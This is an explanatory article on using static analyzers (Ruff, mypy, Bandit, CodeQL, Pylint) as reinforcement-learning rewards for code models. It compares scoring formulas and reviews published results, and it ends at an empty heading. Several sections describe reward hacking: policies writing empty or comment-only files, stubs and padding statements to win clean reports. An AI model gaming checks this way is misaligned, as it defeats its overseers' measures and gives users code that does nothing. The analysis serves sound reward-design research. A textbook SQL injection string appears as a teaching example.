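# Linters, type checkers and static analyzers as reward signals for code models

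## What the tools check, and how training uses their reports

A static analyzer inspects source code without running it. Programmers have long used these tools to find style problems, type errors and security flaws before code goes into service. Researchers now also use them as a source of reward when training code models (language models that write programs). In reinforcement learning, a code model writes a program, and a training system scores it and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring programs more likely. The score usually comes from unit tests, short checks that run the program on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. Some researchers add a score from an analyzer, or use it in place of the tests, hoping the model will learn to write safer code that is easier to maintain. What the model can learn from an analyzer's score depends on which problems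 the analyzer detects.

Static analyzers fall roughly into three families. Linters report style problems and likely mistakes, type checkers report operations that do not fit the declared or inferred types of the data, and security scanners report patterns or data flows associated with vulnerabilities. Each problem a tool reports is called a finding and usually has a rule name, a line number and a severity.

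### Three kinds of analyzer on one function

The Python function below belongs to an imaginary web shop and counts the orders of one customer.

```
 1  import sqlite3
 2  from flask import request
 3
 4  def count_orders() -> str:
 5      name = request.args["name"]
 6      limit = 100
 7      query = "SELECT id FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
 8      cursor = sqlite3.connect("shop.db").cursor()
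 9      cursor.execute(query)
10      rows = cursor.fetchall()
11      return len(rows)
```

The function returns the right number for a web request that names the customer Alice, so a unit test that checks this number passes. The code still has three faults. It never uses the variable `limit`. Line 4 declares that the function returns a string, but line 11 returns an integer. Line 7 inserts text from the web request directly into a database query.

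A linter first parses the code into an abstract syntax tree, in which each node represents an element such as an assignment, a call or a string. Its rules are patterns to match in that tree. To find unused variables, a linter can collect the names that a function assigns and the names that it reads, then report any that are assigned but never read. If a function assigns `limit` but never reads it, Ruff, a Python linter, reports the variable under rule F841. The rule's documentation, Astral's *unused-variable (F841)*, explains that such a variable is likely a mistake and confuses the reader. In this case, the programmer may have meant to limit the number of rows and forgotten to apply the limit.

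A type checker works out what kind of value each expression has. The built-in function `len` always returns an integer, so line 11 returns an integer, but line 4 declares that the function returns a string. The type checker mypy reports `Incompatible return value type (got "int", expected "str")`, one of the checks described in mypy's *Error codes enabled by default*. If the programmer doesn't declare a variable's type, mypy infers it from the first value assigned to the variable. But inside a function with no annotations, according to mypy's *Type inference and type annotations*, every local variable gets the type `Any`, which is compatible with everything. If the programmer deleted `-> str` from line 4, mypy in its default configuration would report nothing about this function. A stricter configuration reports the missing annotation itself. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training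 Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, used mypy's findings as part of a training reward. Their example is a temperature converter that has both kinds of problem. It lacks a return annotation, and it does arithmetic on a temperature that its signature declares to be a string.

Wrong annotations escape unit tests because Python ignores them when it runs the program. *Navigating the Python Type Jungle* (Nacu and Lucanu, 2025) gives the example of an addition function whose annotations specify two dictionaries and a list; it runs exactly as it did with correct annotations. Python also has no official static type system. As *PyTy* (Chow, Di Grazia and Pradel, 2024) explains, the language leaves checking to third-party tools whose type systems differ, so two type checkers can report different errors on the same file. A type-checker reward therefore depends on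 which tool is used and how it is configured.

The third fault is the dangerous one, because a visitor who enters `x' OR '1'='1` as a name closes the quotation mark early and adds a condition that is always true. The function then counts everybody's orders. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the query language SQL. OpenSSF's *CWE-89* gives an example in which a student's "name" contains a `DROP TABLE` command that deletes the table of students.

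Security scanners look for this flaw in two different ways. Bandit, a scanner for Python, works much like a linter. It builds a syntax tree of each file and runs plugins against the nodes. Its plugin B608 looks for strings that resemble SQL statements and are built by concatenation, `%` formatting or an f-string. Line 7 fits the pattern, so Bandit reports a possible injection with medium severity and low confidence. According to Bandit's *B608*, confidence rises to medium only if the string is inside a call to `execute` or `executemany`, and `count_orders` builds its query two lines before executing it. Ruff has its own version of the check, derived from a Bandit plugin for another linter according to Astral's *hardcoded-sql-expression (S608)*, so Ruff can belong to both the linter and security scanner families, depending on which rules a user switches on.

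CodeQL, GitHub's analysis engine, traces how data moves through a program. It builds a data-flow graph, which CodeQL's *About data flow analysis* describes as having nodes for program elements that carry values at run time and edges that show where those values can go. An `if` statement appears in the syntax tree but not in this graph, because it carries no value. Ordinary data-flow analysis follows a value only while it stays the same. Taint tracking adds edges for values derived from it. For example, after `y = x + 1`, `y` differs from `x`, but anyone who controls `x` can influence `y`. The analysis also needs a list of sources, where untrusted data enters, and sinks, where that data does harm. CodeQL's *Analyzing data flow in Python* describes predefined sources, such as remote network input, and predefined sinks, such as the execution of SQL statements.

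In `count_orders` the taint starts at `request.args` on line 5, enters `name`, passes through the concatenation on line 7 into `query`, and arrives at `cursor.execute` on line 9. Nothing on the way makes the text harmless, so CodeQL has a complete path to report. CodeQL's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources* assigns this query a security severity of 8.8 and rates its precision as high. It also recommends the standard repair, a query parameter:

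```
cursor.execute("SELECT id FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", (name,))
```

The database library now treats the name purely as data. The code no longer contains the string-building that Bandit matches or the unsafe path that CodeQL traces.

### False positives, false negatives and the CWE list

A false positive is a finding where the code has no fault, and a false negative is a fault that the tool does not report. A GitHub discussion thread, *Python SQL Injection not being detected for CWE-089*, shows the trade-off between the two. Bandit reported an SQL string that a user's function assembled and returned, but CodeQL did not. A CodeQL maintainer replied that building such a string is safe in itself and becomes a vulnerability only if user-controlled data goes into it and the program then executes it. If the program only ever fills the string with fixed values, Bandit's finding is a false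 positive. But the maintainer also acknowledged that CodeQL had no model of DataFrames, the tables of the pandas library, and that this was at least one reason it would not find the flaw. If untrusted data did reach the database by that route, CodeQL's failure to report it was a false negative.

Better engineering can reduce both false positives and false negatives, but it cannot eliminate both for every program. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no algorithm can decide, for all programs, whether a program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. For example, suppose an SQL injection analyzer always finished and correctly determined whether user input can reach a database call. For any program P that doesn't interact with users or databases, we could write a second program that runs P and then passes raw user input to `cursor.execute`. The second program is vulnerable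 exactly when P halts, because otherwise the dangerous line never runs. The analyzer could therefore determine whether any such P halts, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. A tool could avoid all false negatives by reporting every program, or all false positives by reporting none, but useful tools fall between these extremes.

The theorem applies only to what programs do when they run. A linter can therefore check a rule about the text alone, such as a maximum line length, without error, though the violations it finds may not matter.

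Analyzers reach practical limits long before the theoretical one. CodeQL's documentation lists several obstacles to building a complete data-flow graph: library functions whose source code is unavailable, calls whose target isn't known until run time, and pairs of variables that refer to the same object, so that a write to one changes the other. Tracing data through a whole program is also much slower and less precise than tracing it within one function.

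Yao and colleagues found CodeQL unexpectedly ineffective on their security benchmark and wrote their own detector. They leaned towards soundness, accepting more false positives in order to miss as few vulnerabilities as possible. The detector rewrites each program so that every variable is assigned a value only once, then follows the possible execution paths from user inputs to database calls. It applies conservative criteria when deciding whether an input has been cleaned. Yao and colleagues argue that this approach pushes the model towards code that is easier to reason about. Accepting more false positives seems sensible for training, where no human has to read through them, but the model also learns to avoid safe constructions that the detector fails to recognise.

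Researchers compare findings across tools using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list maintained by the American non-profit MITRE that numbers types of weakness rather than individual bugs in particular products. For example, Bandit and CodeQL both label SQL injection findings CWE-89. The detector of Yao and colleagues covers 18 CWE types, including command injection and path traversal (a request that reaches files outside the intended folder), so a clean report from it gives no information about the other types.

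### From a report to an update

The model being trained is called the policy. Given a task description, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word fragment or symbol), and therefore to every program it might write. In each training cycle, the system samples a program, called a rollout, from the policy. It runs tests and analyzers on the program and combines their results into a single number, the reward. The part from the tests is the test reward, and the part from the analyzer's findings is the quality reward. An update then changes the policy's parameters to make programs with high rewards more probable. In the basic scheme, the policy receives only this number, without the rule name or line number from the finding, so it has to learn over many rollouts which habits raise the reward.

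Analyzers suit this cycle because they are automatic and repeatable. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, groups them with compilers and tests as deterministic, tool-grounded rewards. The same program gets the same result throughout training, whereas a reward from another learned model may drift as models change.

The reward alone does not determine the update. A reward of 0.6 is good news on a task where the policy usually gets 0.2 and bad news where it usually gets 0.9, so the algorithms work with the advantage, the amount by which a rollout did better or worse than expected. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method of Yao and colleagues, typically trains a second network, the value model or critic, to predict the expected reward, and derives the advantage of each token from those predictions. For every token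 it then compares the probability under the new policy with the probability under the old one. With ρ for this ratio, A for the advantage and ε for a small constant such as 0.2, PPO maximises

`min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)`

where "clip" holds the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. If the advantage is positive, raising a token's probability pays off only until the ratio reaches 1.2; if it is negative, lowering the probability pays off only down to 0.8. The limit keeps one lucky or unlucky rollout from changing the policy too much, which matters when rewards are sparse and vary widely.

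Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) needs no value model. It samples a group of G programs for the same task and uses the group itself as the standard of comparison. The advantage of program i, with reward r_i, is

`A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)`

that is, the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token of the program receives this advantage, and the update limits the probability ratio much as PPO does.

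Suppose the policy writes four versions of `count_orders`, all four pass every test, and only one uses a query parameter. If the only reward is 1 for passing the tests, every reward equals the mean, so all four advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Now add a quality reward of 1 for a program without security findings. The rewards become 2, 1, 1 and 1, with a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The version with the parameter gets an advantage of about +1.73, and the others get about −0.58 each. A quality reward of 0.1 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale. When every program in a group gets the same test reward, even a quality reward with a very small weight determines the whole update.

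### What passing tests leaves out

Such ties should become more common as models improve, and when nearly every program passes, tests no longer show which one is better. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies with new experiments, reports that the best system had reached 97% by September 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of repairs to real software projects. Part of that score may reflect contamination, since OpenAI dropped the benchmark in February 2026 because it considered it increasingly contaminated.

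A programmer could write a unit test that sends `x' OR '1'='1` to `count_orders` and checks the result. But someone would have to foresee each flaw and write such attacks separately for each task, which Yao and colleagues consider too expensive and too limited in coverage. An analyzer applies the same rules to any program. Ordinary tests also can't detect the unused variable or the wrong annotation, because neither changes what the function returns.

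The gap is large where researchers have measured it with real attacks. BaxBench, a benchmark of complete web back ends, runs exploits against the generated applications, and Kadam reports that the exploits succeed on around half of the programs that work correctly. In Kadam's own tests on SusVibes, a benchmark built from real code repositories, frontier coding agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks. The evidence on maintainability is weaker because it relies on proxies such as verbosity. One comparison in the review found code by agents 2.3 times as verbose as code in 473 open-source Python repositories. Kadam also found that security and maintainability rise with general capability across thirteen current models, so stronger models appear to close part of the gap without any reward from an analyzer.

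## Turning a list of findings into a score

An analyzer returns a list of findings, but the training algorithm needs one number for each program. Researchers have tried several rules for turning the list into a number, and each rule rewards some changes to a program more than others. To compare the rules, suppose the policy writes a program of 20 statements and the analyzer reports two findings: an unused variable (low severity) and an SQL query built by concatenation (medium severity).

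### All-or-nothing scores

Yao and colleagues used the simplest rule in their training framework, REAL:

`quality reward = 1 if the detector reports nothing, 0 otherwise`

The example program scores 0. It would still score 0 if the policy switched to a query parameter but left the unused variable in place, as would a program with fifty findings. Only a clean report is rewarded, so the policy learns to avoid anything the detector might report. A false positive lowers the score as much as a real vulnerability does. On the tasks where mypy is the detector, a missing type annotation lowers it as much as dividing a string by a number.

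The rule gives a useful signal only if the policy sometimes writes a clean program. If every attempt has at least one finding, all of them score 0, and the policy gets no credit for going from ten findings to one. This was not a serious problem for Yao and colleagues, whose models wrote clean programs on 14% to 88% of tasks before reinforcement learning, depending on the model and the dataset.

A yes-or-no score also stops being informative once nearly every program is clean. *SLMFix* (2025), which trains a small model to repair programs in specialised languages, takes its yes-or-no score from a validator that checks properties such as syntax and types. As more programs in a batch pass, training shifts weight from that score to whether the program does what the user asked for.

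### Severity weights

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, wanted one score for many kinds of problem. They started from a list of code weaknesses by the Consortium for Information & Software Quality, an industry standards group. The list is written in ordinary language and has no official implementation, so they wrote a Python library, codequal_analyzer, that checks for many of the weaknesses by running existing tools in parallel. Radon and Xenon measure complexity, Vulture looks for unused code, and Pylint, a linter, checks structure, naming and documentation. Bandit checks security and mypy checks types. They also added their own checks for problems these tools miss, such as string concatenation inside loops, empty exception handlers and locks that are never released.

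The library assigns each finding one of five severities. With N for the number of findings at each level, the score is

`W = 0.5·N_info + 1·N_low + 2.5·N_medium + 5·N_high + 10·N_critical`

`quality reward = 1 / (1 + W)`

In the example, W is 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, so the score is 1/(1 + 3.5), or about 0.22. Fixing the query raises the score to 0.5, and also removing the unused variable raises it to 1.

Partial repairs now pay, but very unevenly. Removing a finding of weight w raises the score by

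`w / ((1 + W)(1 + W − w))`

which shrinks quickly as W grows. In a program with 100 low-severity findings, fixing one of them raises the score from 0.0099 to 0.0100. Fixing the last one raises it from 0.5 to 1. This effect can outweigh severity altogether. Suppose a program has one critical vulnerability and 20 low-severity findings. Fixing the vulnerability earns 0.015, about a thirtieth of what the policy earns by deleting the only unused variable in an otherwise clean program. The rule pays far more for polishing programs that are almost clean than for repairing bad ones.

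GRPO's scaling can magnify small differences, but not when one program in the group is much better than the rest. Suppose four programs pass the same tests and have W values of 0, 50, 100 and 100. Their advantages are about +1.73, −0.56, −0.58 and −0.58. The program with W = 50 is half as bad as the last two, but the update discourages it almost as strongly.

W also tends to grow with program length, since more code gives the tools more to report. The formula does not adjust for length, so writing less code is another way to raise the score. The models that Robeyns and Aitchison trained with the quality reward wrote shorter programs on average than their control models, though the shorter code may simply be better.

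### Density scores and padding

Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, used a score that takes length into account. They trained diffusion language models, which refine a whole program over many steps instead of writing it from left to right, and one of their rewards was Pylint's overall score divided by 10. Pylint's *Standard Checkers* gives the default formula for that score, which in slightly tidier notation is

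`max(0, 0 if fatal else 10 − 10 · (5·error + warning + refactor + convention) / statement)`

Here `statement` is the number of statements, and each other name is the number of messages in that Pylint category. According to the Pylint manual that Arch Linux distributes, a convention message means that the code breaks a programming standard, a refactor message means bad structure, a warning means a Python-specific problem, an error means a probable bug, and a fatal message means that Pylint could not continue.

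If both findings in the example count as warnings, Pylint's score is 10 − 10 · 2/20 = 9, and the quality reward is 0.9. If the query counts as an error instead, the reward is 0.7.

Now suppose the policy fixes neither warning and adds 20 harmless statements, such as `total += 0`, that draw no findings. The program now has two warnings in 40 statements, so the reward rises to 0.95. Fixing one of the warnings would have raised it by the same amount. The policy can also keep padding after it runs out of easy fixes. At 200 statements, the two warnings lower the reward by only 0.01.

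Pylint partly protects against this padding because by default it reports any function with more than 50 statements. But the policy could spread the filler over several functions, or add enough filler to outweigh the extra finding. Two findings in 50 statements give a reward of 0.96, and three findings give a higher reward once the program has more than 75 statements. In the experiments of Ouyang and colleagues, a limit of 256 tokens per program left little room for padding. Some of their mixed rewards lengthened programs without making them more accurate, but those rewards had several other terms, so this is weak evidence of padding.

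Dividing by length also gives each finding a large effect on the score of a short program. In a program of five statements, a single error lowers the score to 0. Ten errors give the same score, so fixing nine of them does not increase the policy's reward.

### A fixed price for each finding

Dividing by a fixed number instead of the program's own length would remove the profit from padding. The score would then be a simple penalty that starts at 1 and loses a set amount for each finding. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, describe their security term as a penalty on Bandit's findings. Their full reward is

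`R = 0.6 · R_func + 0.4 · R_sec`

where R_func measures whether the program works. R_sec lies between 0 and 1, and a program without findings gets 1. Sijwali and Saha do not give a formula for how much each finding takes away. One simple possibility, with prices invented for illustration, is

`R_sec = max(0, 1 − 0.1·N_low − 0.25·N_medium)`

The example would then score 0.65, and the total reward R would lose 0.4 · 0.35 = 0.14. Fixing the query raises R_sec by 0.25 whether it is the first repair or the last, so there is an incentive to keep making repairs, and the easiest ones give the most reward for the effort. This incentive disappears when findings push the score past its floor of 0. Four medium findings already bring the score to 0, so a fifth adds no penalty. Longer programs again risk more findings, so this rule also favours short ones.

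The table compares a real repair of the example with padding.

| Rule | Original program | Query fixed | 20 clean statements added |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing (Yao and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/(1+W) (Robeyns and Aitchison) | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Pylint score divided by 10 (Ouyang and colleagues) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Fixed penalties (invented prices) | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

These rules all discard the line number of a finding. *BoT-GRPO* (2026), a variant of GRPO that accepts a separate reward for each token, can make use of it. In its example for React, a library for building web interfaces, token t receives

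`r_t = w_g · G + w_s · S_t`

where G scores the whole program, S_t is a local signal for that token, and w_g and w_s are weights. Tokens on the line with the error get the full penalty, and tokens a few lines away get a smaller one. The policy learns more directly what to change, provided that the analyzer reports the line that needs changing. In `count_orders`, the path that CodeQL traces ends on line 9, where the program executes the query, but the repair has to start with the concatenation on line 7. If the report gives line 9, the faulty line gets only the reduced penalty for a neighbour.

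### Choosing rules, versions and tasks

The formula counts only what the analyzer is configured to report. By default, Pylint allows a function five arguments, 12 branches and 15 local variables, and a line 100 characters. A programmer can ignore a finding that makes no sense in context, but the policy loses reward for every finding. Rules like these are also easy to get around. For example, Pylint doesn't require docstrings in functions whose names begin with an underscore, so the policy could rename a function instead of documenting it. Some of the custom checks in codequal_analyzer are debatable too. The library reports `while True` loops without a break, which are normal in a server that should run until someone stops it.

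For mypy, the most important choice is whether to report missing annotations. Yao and colleagues turned on this check. Under the default configuration, a policy could get a clean report by omitting annotations.

Combining tools creates another problem, because two of them may report the same fault. For example, Vulture and Pylint can both detect an unused import. A system that adds up their reports would penalize the policy twice for one mistake, giving that mistake more weight than its severity warrants.

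Ouyang and colleagues fixed both the Pylint version and its set of rules so that the same program would get the same reward throughout training. The version matters because, according to Pylint's FAQ, the default score had no lower bound before version 2.13.0. A program with two errors in five statements would have scored −10, or −1 after division by 10, where the current formula gives 0. An old configuration file can bring back the old formula even in a new version. The reward can also depend on the Python installation, because Pylint bases its version-dependent checks on the Python version that runs it unless the user specifies another. Pylint also reports an import it can't find as an error, so a package missing from the training machine could lower the reward five times as much as a warning would.

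Finally, the tasks have to give the analyzer something to report. Robeyns and Aitchison found that the problems in standard collections of programming exercises were too simple to distinguish solutions by quality. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to generate new problems that would expose weaknesses in areas such as error handling, passwords and calls to other programs, and trained on 200 of them. Sijwali and Saha used programming-contest problems, and in their evaluation Bandit reported no issues in any program, so R_sec was always 1 and couldn't favour one program over another.

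### Broken and empty files

Bandit works from a syntax tree, so it cannot check a file that doesn't parse. If the training system only counts findings, broken code gets the full security score. Sijwali and Saha's figures suggest that this happened. Before training, they tested three models on contest problems. StarCoder2-7B wrote valid Python only 20% of the time, but 99.7% of its programs counted as free of security findings, the highest share of the three. DeepSeek-6.7B wrote valid Python 83% of the time and had the lowest share of clean programs, 96.3%. In the later evaluation of their own trained models, between 40% and 85% of the programs were not valid Python, and all of them counted as secure. With their weights, a program that doesn't parse still earns 0.4 out of 1.

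Other training systems handle broken code separately. Yao and colleagues set the whole reward to −1 if a program fails to run, which is lower than any running program can score. *SynthFix* (2026), a system for repairing vulnerabilities, adds up several signals, including ones from a linter and the security scanner Semgrep, and applies a large penalty if the code doesn't parse. Ouyang and colleagues compute the Pylint score only for programs that parse.

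An empty file is harder to deal with, because it does parse. All-or-nothing scores, severity weights and fixed penalties all give it a score of 1 if the analyzer finds nothing to report. Pylint's formula divides by the number of statements, which is zero here, so the training system has to assign a value, and 0 is the safe choice. But a model can get around a special rule for empty files by writing a single harmless statement, and the analyzer has no information about what the program was supposed to do.

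### Running time

Ouyang and colleagues sampled ten programs for each task, so 1,000 tasks would require 10,000 analyses. At one second each, these would take almost three hours if they ran one after another. Linters and similar tools are fast enough for this. Robeyns and Aitchison report that codequal_analyzer runs all its tools in well under a second per rollout. In the DiffuCoder experiments of Ouyang and colleagues, a rollout took 26.5 seconds with Pylint as the reward and 29.3 seconds with unit tests. When they added Pylint to a reward that already included tests and a syntax check, the time stayed at about 29.7 seconds, because generating the program and running the tests took so long that the linter made no noticeable difference.

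Security scanners can be much slower. In *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (2026), scanners were used to correct programs while a model was still generating them. Bandit added 36% to the generation time and Semgrep added 288%, while CodeQL timed out. Training needs only one analysis of each finished program, so these percentages don't carry over directly, but they suggest that a deep data-flow analysis could slow training considerably. Yao and colleagues kept their detector simple by not analysing each call to a function separately, which they found sufficient because the programs in their tasks were short and self-contained. In a large project, where the same function may receive safe data from one caller and untrusted data from another, this shortcut would produce more false positives, and the policy would lose reward for them.

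## Combining the score with unit tests, and the problem of trivial code

An analyzer finds almost nothing to report in a program that does nothing. Yao and colleagues ran into this problem in early experiments on PurpleLLaMA, a collection of tasks that test whether models write insecure code. When they rewarded the model only for a clean report, it learned to write empty files or files containing only comments. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

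A policy can get the same reward with a stub, a program that runs and draws no findings but does none of the requested work. For the web shop's function, it could submit this:

```
def count_orders() -> int:
    return 0
```

The stub has no unused variables, its annotation is correct, and it contains no database query to attack. If the linter requires a docstring, the policy can add one. The stub returns the right number for customers who have never ordered anything, so it may pass a few tests. But it will not pass them all, which is why Yao and colleagues added unit tests to the reward.

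### Training with one reward and with both

Yao and colleagues used PPO to train the 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, an open code model. They prepared three datasets. SecCodePLT+ has 655 training and 164 test tasks where many kinds of security flaw can arise. SafeSQL has 339 training and 85 test tasks about database queries, and GPT-4.1 developed these tasks from seed programs. APPS+ has 2,038 training and 519 test tasks, all algorithmic problems, and its quality check measures maintainability instead of security.

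The reward for a program that runs is

`reward = α · quality + (1 − α) · tests`

where "quality" is their all-or-nothing score, "tests" is the share of unit tests that the program passes, and α sets the balance between them. Yao and colleagues describe the result as an average of the two, which corresponds to α = 0.5. A program that doesn't run gets −1.

They then repeated the training with only one of the two rewards. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of test tasks where the program passes all the tests, the percentage where it has no findings, and the percentage where both are true (the joint pass rate).

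| Model | Training reward | SecCodePLT+ | SafeSQL | APPS+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | none | 13 / 36 / 4 | 41 / 54 / 20 | 20 / 22 / 5 |
| 0.5B | tests only | 73 / 14 / 9 | 78 / 5 / 2 | 25 / 17 / 8 |
| 0.5B | quality only | 7 / 93 / 7 | 35 / 100 / 35 | 4 / 100 / 4 |
| 0.5B | both | 59 / 80 / 40 | 76 / 89 / 69 | 31 / 96 / 29 |
| 3B | none | 28 / 34 / 11 | 60 / 46 / 27 | 50 / 14 / 10 |
| 3B | tests only | 77 / 28 / 21 | 86 / 8 / 6 | 56 / 15 / 11 |
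| 3B | quality only | 16 / 90 / 12 | 55 / 100 / 55 | 47 / 94 / 44 |
| 3B | both | 74 / 85 / 60 | 85 / 100 / 85 | 55 / 93 / 52 |
| 7B | none | 30 / 39 / 11 | 65 / 88 / 59 | 59 / 16 / 11 |
| 7B | tests only | 78 / 35 / 29 | 87 / 6 / 4 | 67 / 15 / 12 |
| 7B | quality only | 34 / 84 / 29 | 64 / 100 / 64 | 56 / 94 / 54 |
| 7B | both | 76 / 83 / 62 | 86 / 100 / 86 | 67 / 92 / 62 |

The smallest model did worst when trained on the quality reward alone. On APPS+, 99.8% of its programs were clean, but only 4.4% were correct, down from 19.7% before training. With both rewards, 95.6% were clean and 30.6% were correct. These percentages don't show how many of the incorrect programs were stubs, because stubs and buggy attempts both count as failures.

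The 7B model lost little correctness under the quality reward alone. Its share of correct programs fell from 59% to 56% on APPS+ and from 65% to 64% on SafeSQL, and rose from 30% to 34% on SecCodePLT+. Cleaner starting code is an unlikely explanation, at least on APPS+, where 16% of its programs were clean before training, compared with 22% for the smallest model. A more likely explanation is that the quality reward is the same for a clean stub and a clean working program, so training reinforces whichever kind the model already tends to write. A model that can solve the problem only has to tidy up its solution to earn the reward, while one that usually fails loses little correctness by writing stubs.

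Training with tests alone did similar damage in the other direction. On SafeSQL, it raised the 7B model's share of correct programs from 65% to 87% but cut its share of clean programs from 88% to 6%. The joint pass rate fell from 59% to 4%, so the trained model was much worse than the original for anyone who needed safe database queries. The tests gave safe and unsafe queries the same reward, and the model may have shifted to unsafe ones because building a query from pieces of text was an easier way to get the right answer. On APPS+, the same training hardly changed the share of clean programs.

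Using both rewards gave the highest joint pass rate for every model and dataset. It usually lowered correctness by at most three percentage points compared with tests alone. The exception was the 0.5B model on SecCodePLT+, whose correctness fell from 73% to 59%. The same detector supplied the reward and counted the clean programs, so an independent measure of quality might show smaller gains.

### How a stub can win in a weighted sum

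Adding the tests lowered the reward for trivial code, but the formula can still favor it over working code. With α = 0.5, a clean stub that fails every test earns 0.5. A program that passes every test but has one finding also earns 0.5, so the reward does not favor the working program. If the stub passes one test in ten, it earns 0.55, more than the working program. The penalty of −1 does not apply, because the stub runs.

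The weights that Robeyns and Aitchison chose favour stubs more strongly. Their reward is

`reward = 0.2 · format + 0.3 · tests + 0.5 · quality`

where "format" checks that the model put its answer in a single well-formed code block. A clean stub earns 0.2 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.70. Now take a correct program with the two findings from the earlier example, which give W = 3.5. It earns 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5/4.5, or about 0.61. In general, a correct program beats the stub only if

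`0.5 / (1 + W) > 0.2`

which means that W must be below 1.5. One low-severity finding is acceptable, but a single medium-severity finding makes the correct program worth less than the stub.

These rankings follow from the formula, not from observations of the trained models. In Robeyns and Aitchison's experiments, the quality reward did not reduce the correctness of the two models with 3 billion parameters, but the correctness score of the smallest model, OLMo 2 1B, fell from 0.305 to 0.217. That drop resembles the pattern in Yao and colleagues' results, but a drop in one small model is weak evidence, and it could have causes other than stubs.

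Setting the quality weight α below 0.5 in Yao and colleagues' formula would put a correct program with findings back above a stub that passes no tests. But this does not help on a task that the policy can't yet solve. Suppose three honest attempts fail every test and have findings, and the fourth rollout is a clean stub. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and α. Under GRPO, the stub gets an advantage of +1.73 and the honest attempts get −0.58 each, no matter how small α is.

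The two rewards also differ most in difficulty on hard tasks. On SafeSQL, Yao and colleagues saw the quality reward level off earlier than the test reward. In their example, the 0.5B model first wrote an unsafe query that also joined two conditions with AND where the task required OR. Later it used query parameters but kept the wrong logic, which it corrected only towards the end of training.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of training with several rewards at once, found that a model often concentrates on the easiest reward regardless of the weights. Giving the harder reward a much larger weight can compensate, but the paper reports that even then the model may keep favouring the easy one. A clean static analysis report is usually much easier to get than a full set of passed tests, at least if the program is allowed to do nothing.

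### Counting quality only after the tests pass

A different way to combine the two is to ignore the quality reward until the program works. This is called gating:

`reward = tests + w · quality   if the program passes every test`

`reward = tests                 otherwise`

A stub that passes no tests now earns 0, so it cannot score higher than a working program for any weight w. The table compares the three formulas, using w = 0.5 and an all-or-nothing quality score for the gate. All the figures are calculated. The correct program with findings is the one with W = 3.5.

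| Program | Equal weights | Weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stub that passes no tests | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Clean program that passes 80% of the tests | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Correct program with two findings | 0.50 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Correct program without findings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

The second row shows that the problem extends beyond stubs, which are the extreme case. Both weighted sums give a clean program with a bug a much higher reward than a correct program with findings. Only the gate gives the correct program the higher reward.

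Masud and colleagues recommend this kind of design in their survey. They suggest treating correctness as a constraint and advise against weighted sums in which a high score on a secondary measure can make up for failed tests. Fixed weighted sums are nevertheless common in the work they reviewed. One of their few examples of gating is Posterior-GRPO, which rewards the quality of a model's reasoning only if the resulting code works.

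Liu and colleagues tested gating on mathematics problems, with one reward for correct answers and another for keeping within a length limit. Models did better on correctness when the length reward depended on a correct answer than when correctness merely had a larger weight. With the gate, the weights also had more of their intended effect. The result probably carries over to analyzer findings, since they and length limits are both easy to satisfy by doing less.

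With gating, the policy learns nothing about quality from programs that fail, and it learns nothing at all if every rollout fails every test. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the diffusion model DiffuCoder, for example, the test reward stayed near zero throughout training, while a reward for producing code in the right format quickly approached its maximum.

In that situation, a linter can provide a signal that the tests don't. DiffuCoder solved 67.1% of the tasks in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, when its only reward was Pylint's score, and 53.9% when its only reward came from tests. On LiveCodeBench, which is harder, it solved 15.5% with the Pylint reward and 14.9% with the test reward. So a quality-only reward doesn't always lead to trivial code. But the format reward alone raised the HumanEval result to 65.2%, which suggests that most of the improvement there had little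 to do with Pylint's findings. A reward that only checked whether the code could be parsed lowered the LiveCodeBench result to 7.3%. Ouyang and colleagues think this suggests the policy was learning to write valid code that did the wrong thing.

A training system can also reward progress towards a working program. Sijwali and Saha did this because many of their failed programs crashed or printed nothing. Their functional score is 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error and 0.6 for printing anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. This distinguishes between rollouts that all fail, but it also rewards stubs. Functionality has a weight of 0.6 and security a weight of 0.4, so a program that prints a single word and gets the full security score totals 0.36 + 0.4 = 0.76. A correct program with a security score below 0.4 gets less. Counting the security score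 only for correct programs would fix this and keep the partial credit. The one-word program would then get 0.36, and any correct program at least 0.6.

The gate could require a program to pass only some of the tests. That would let more programs earn a quality reward, but it would also admit some stubs. On a yes-or-no problem, for example, a program that always prints "no" might pass half the tests. Partial credit may also bring little benefit. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared a reward for the share of tests passed with a reward for passing all of them. The pass-rate reward did not reliably produce better models across several base models and training algorithms. Neither reward included a quality term, so the result supports a strict gate only indirectly.

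### Small quality differences under GRPO

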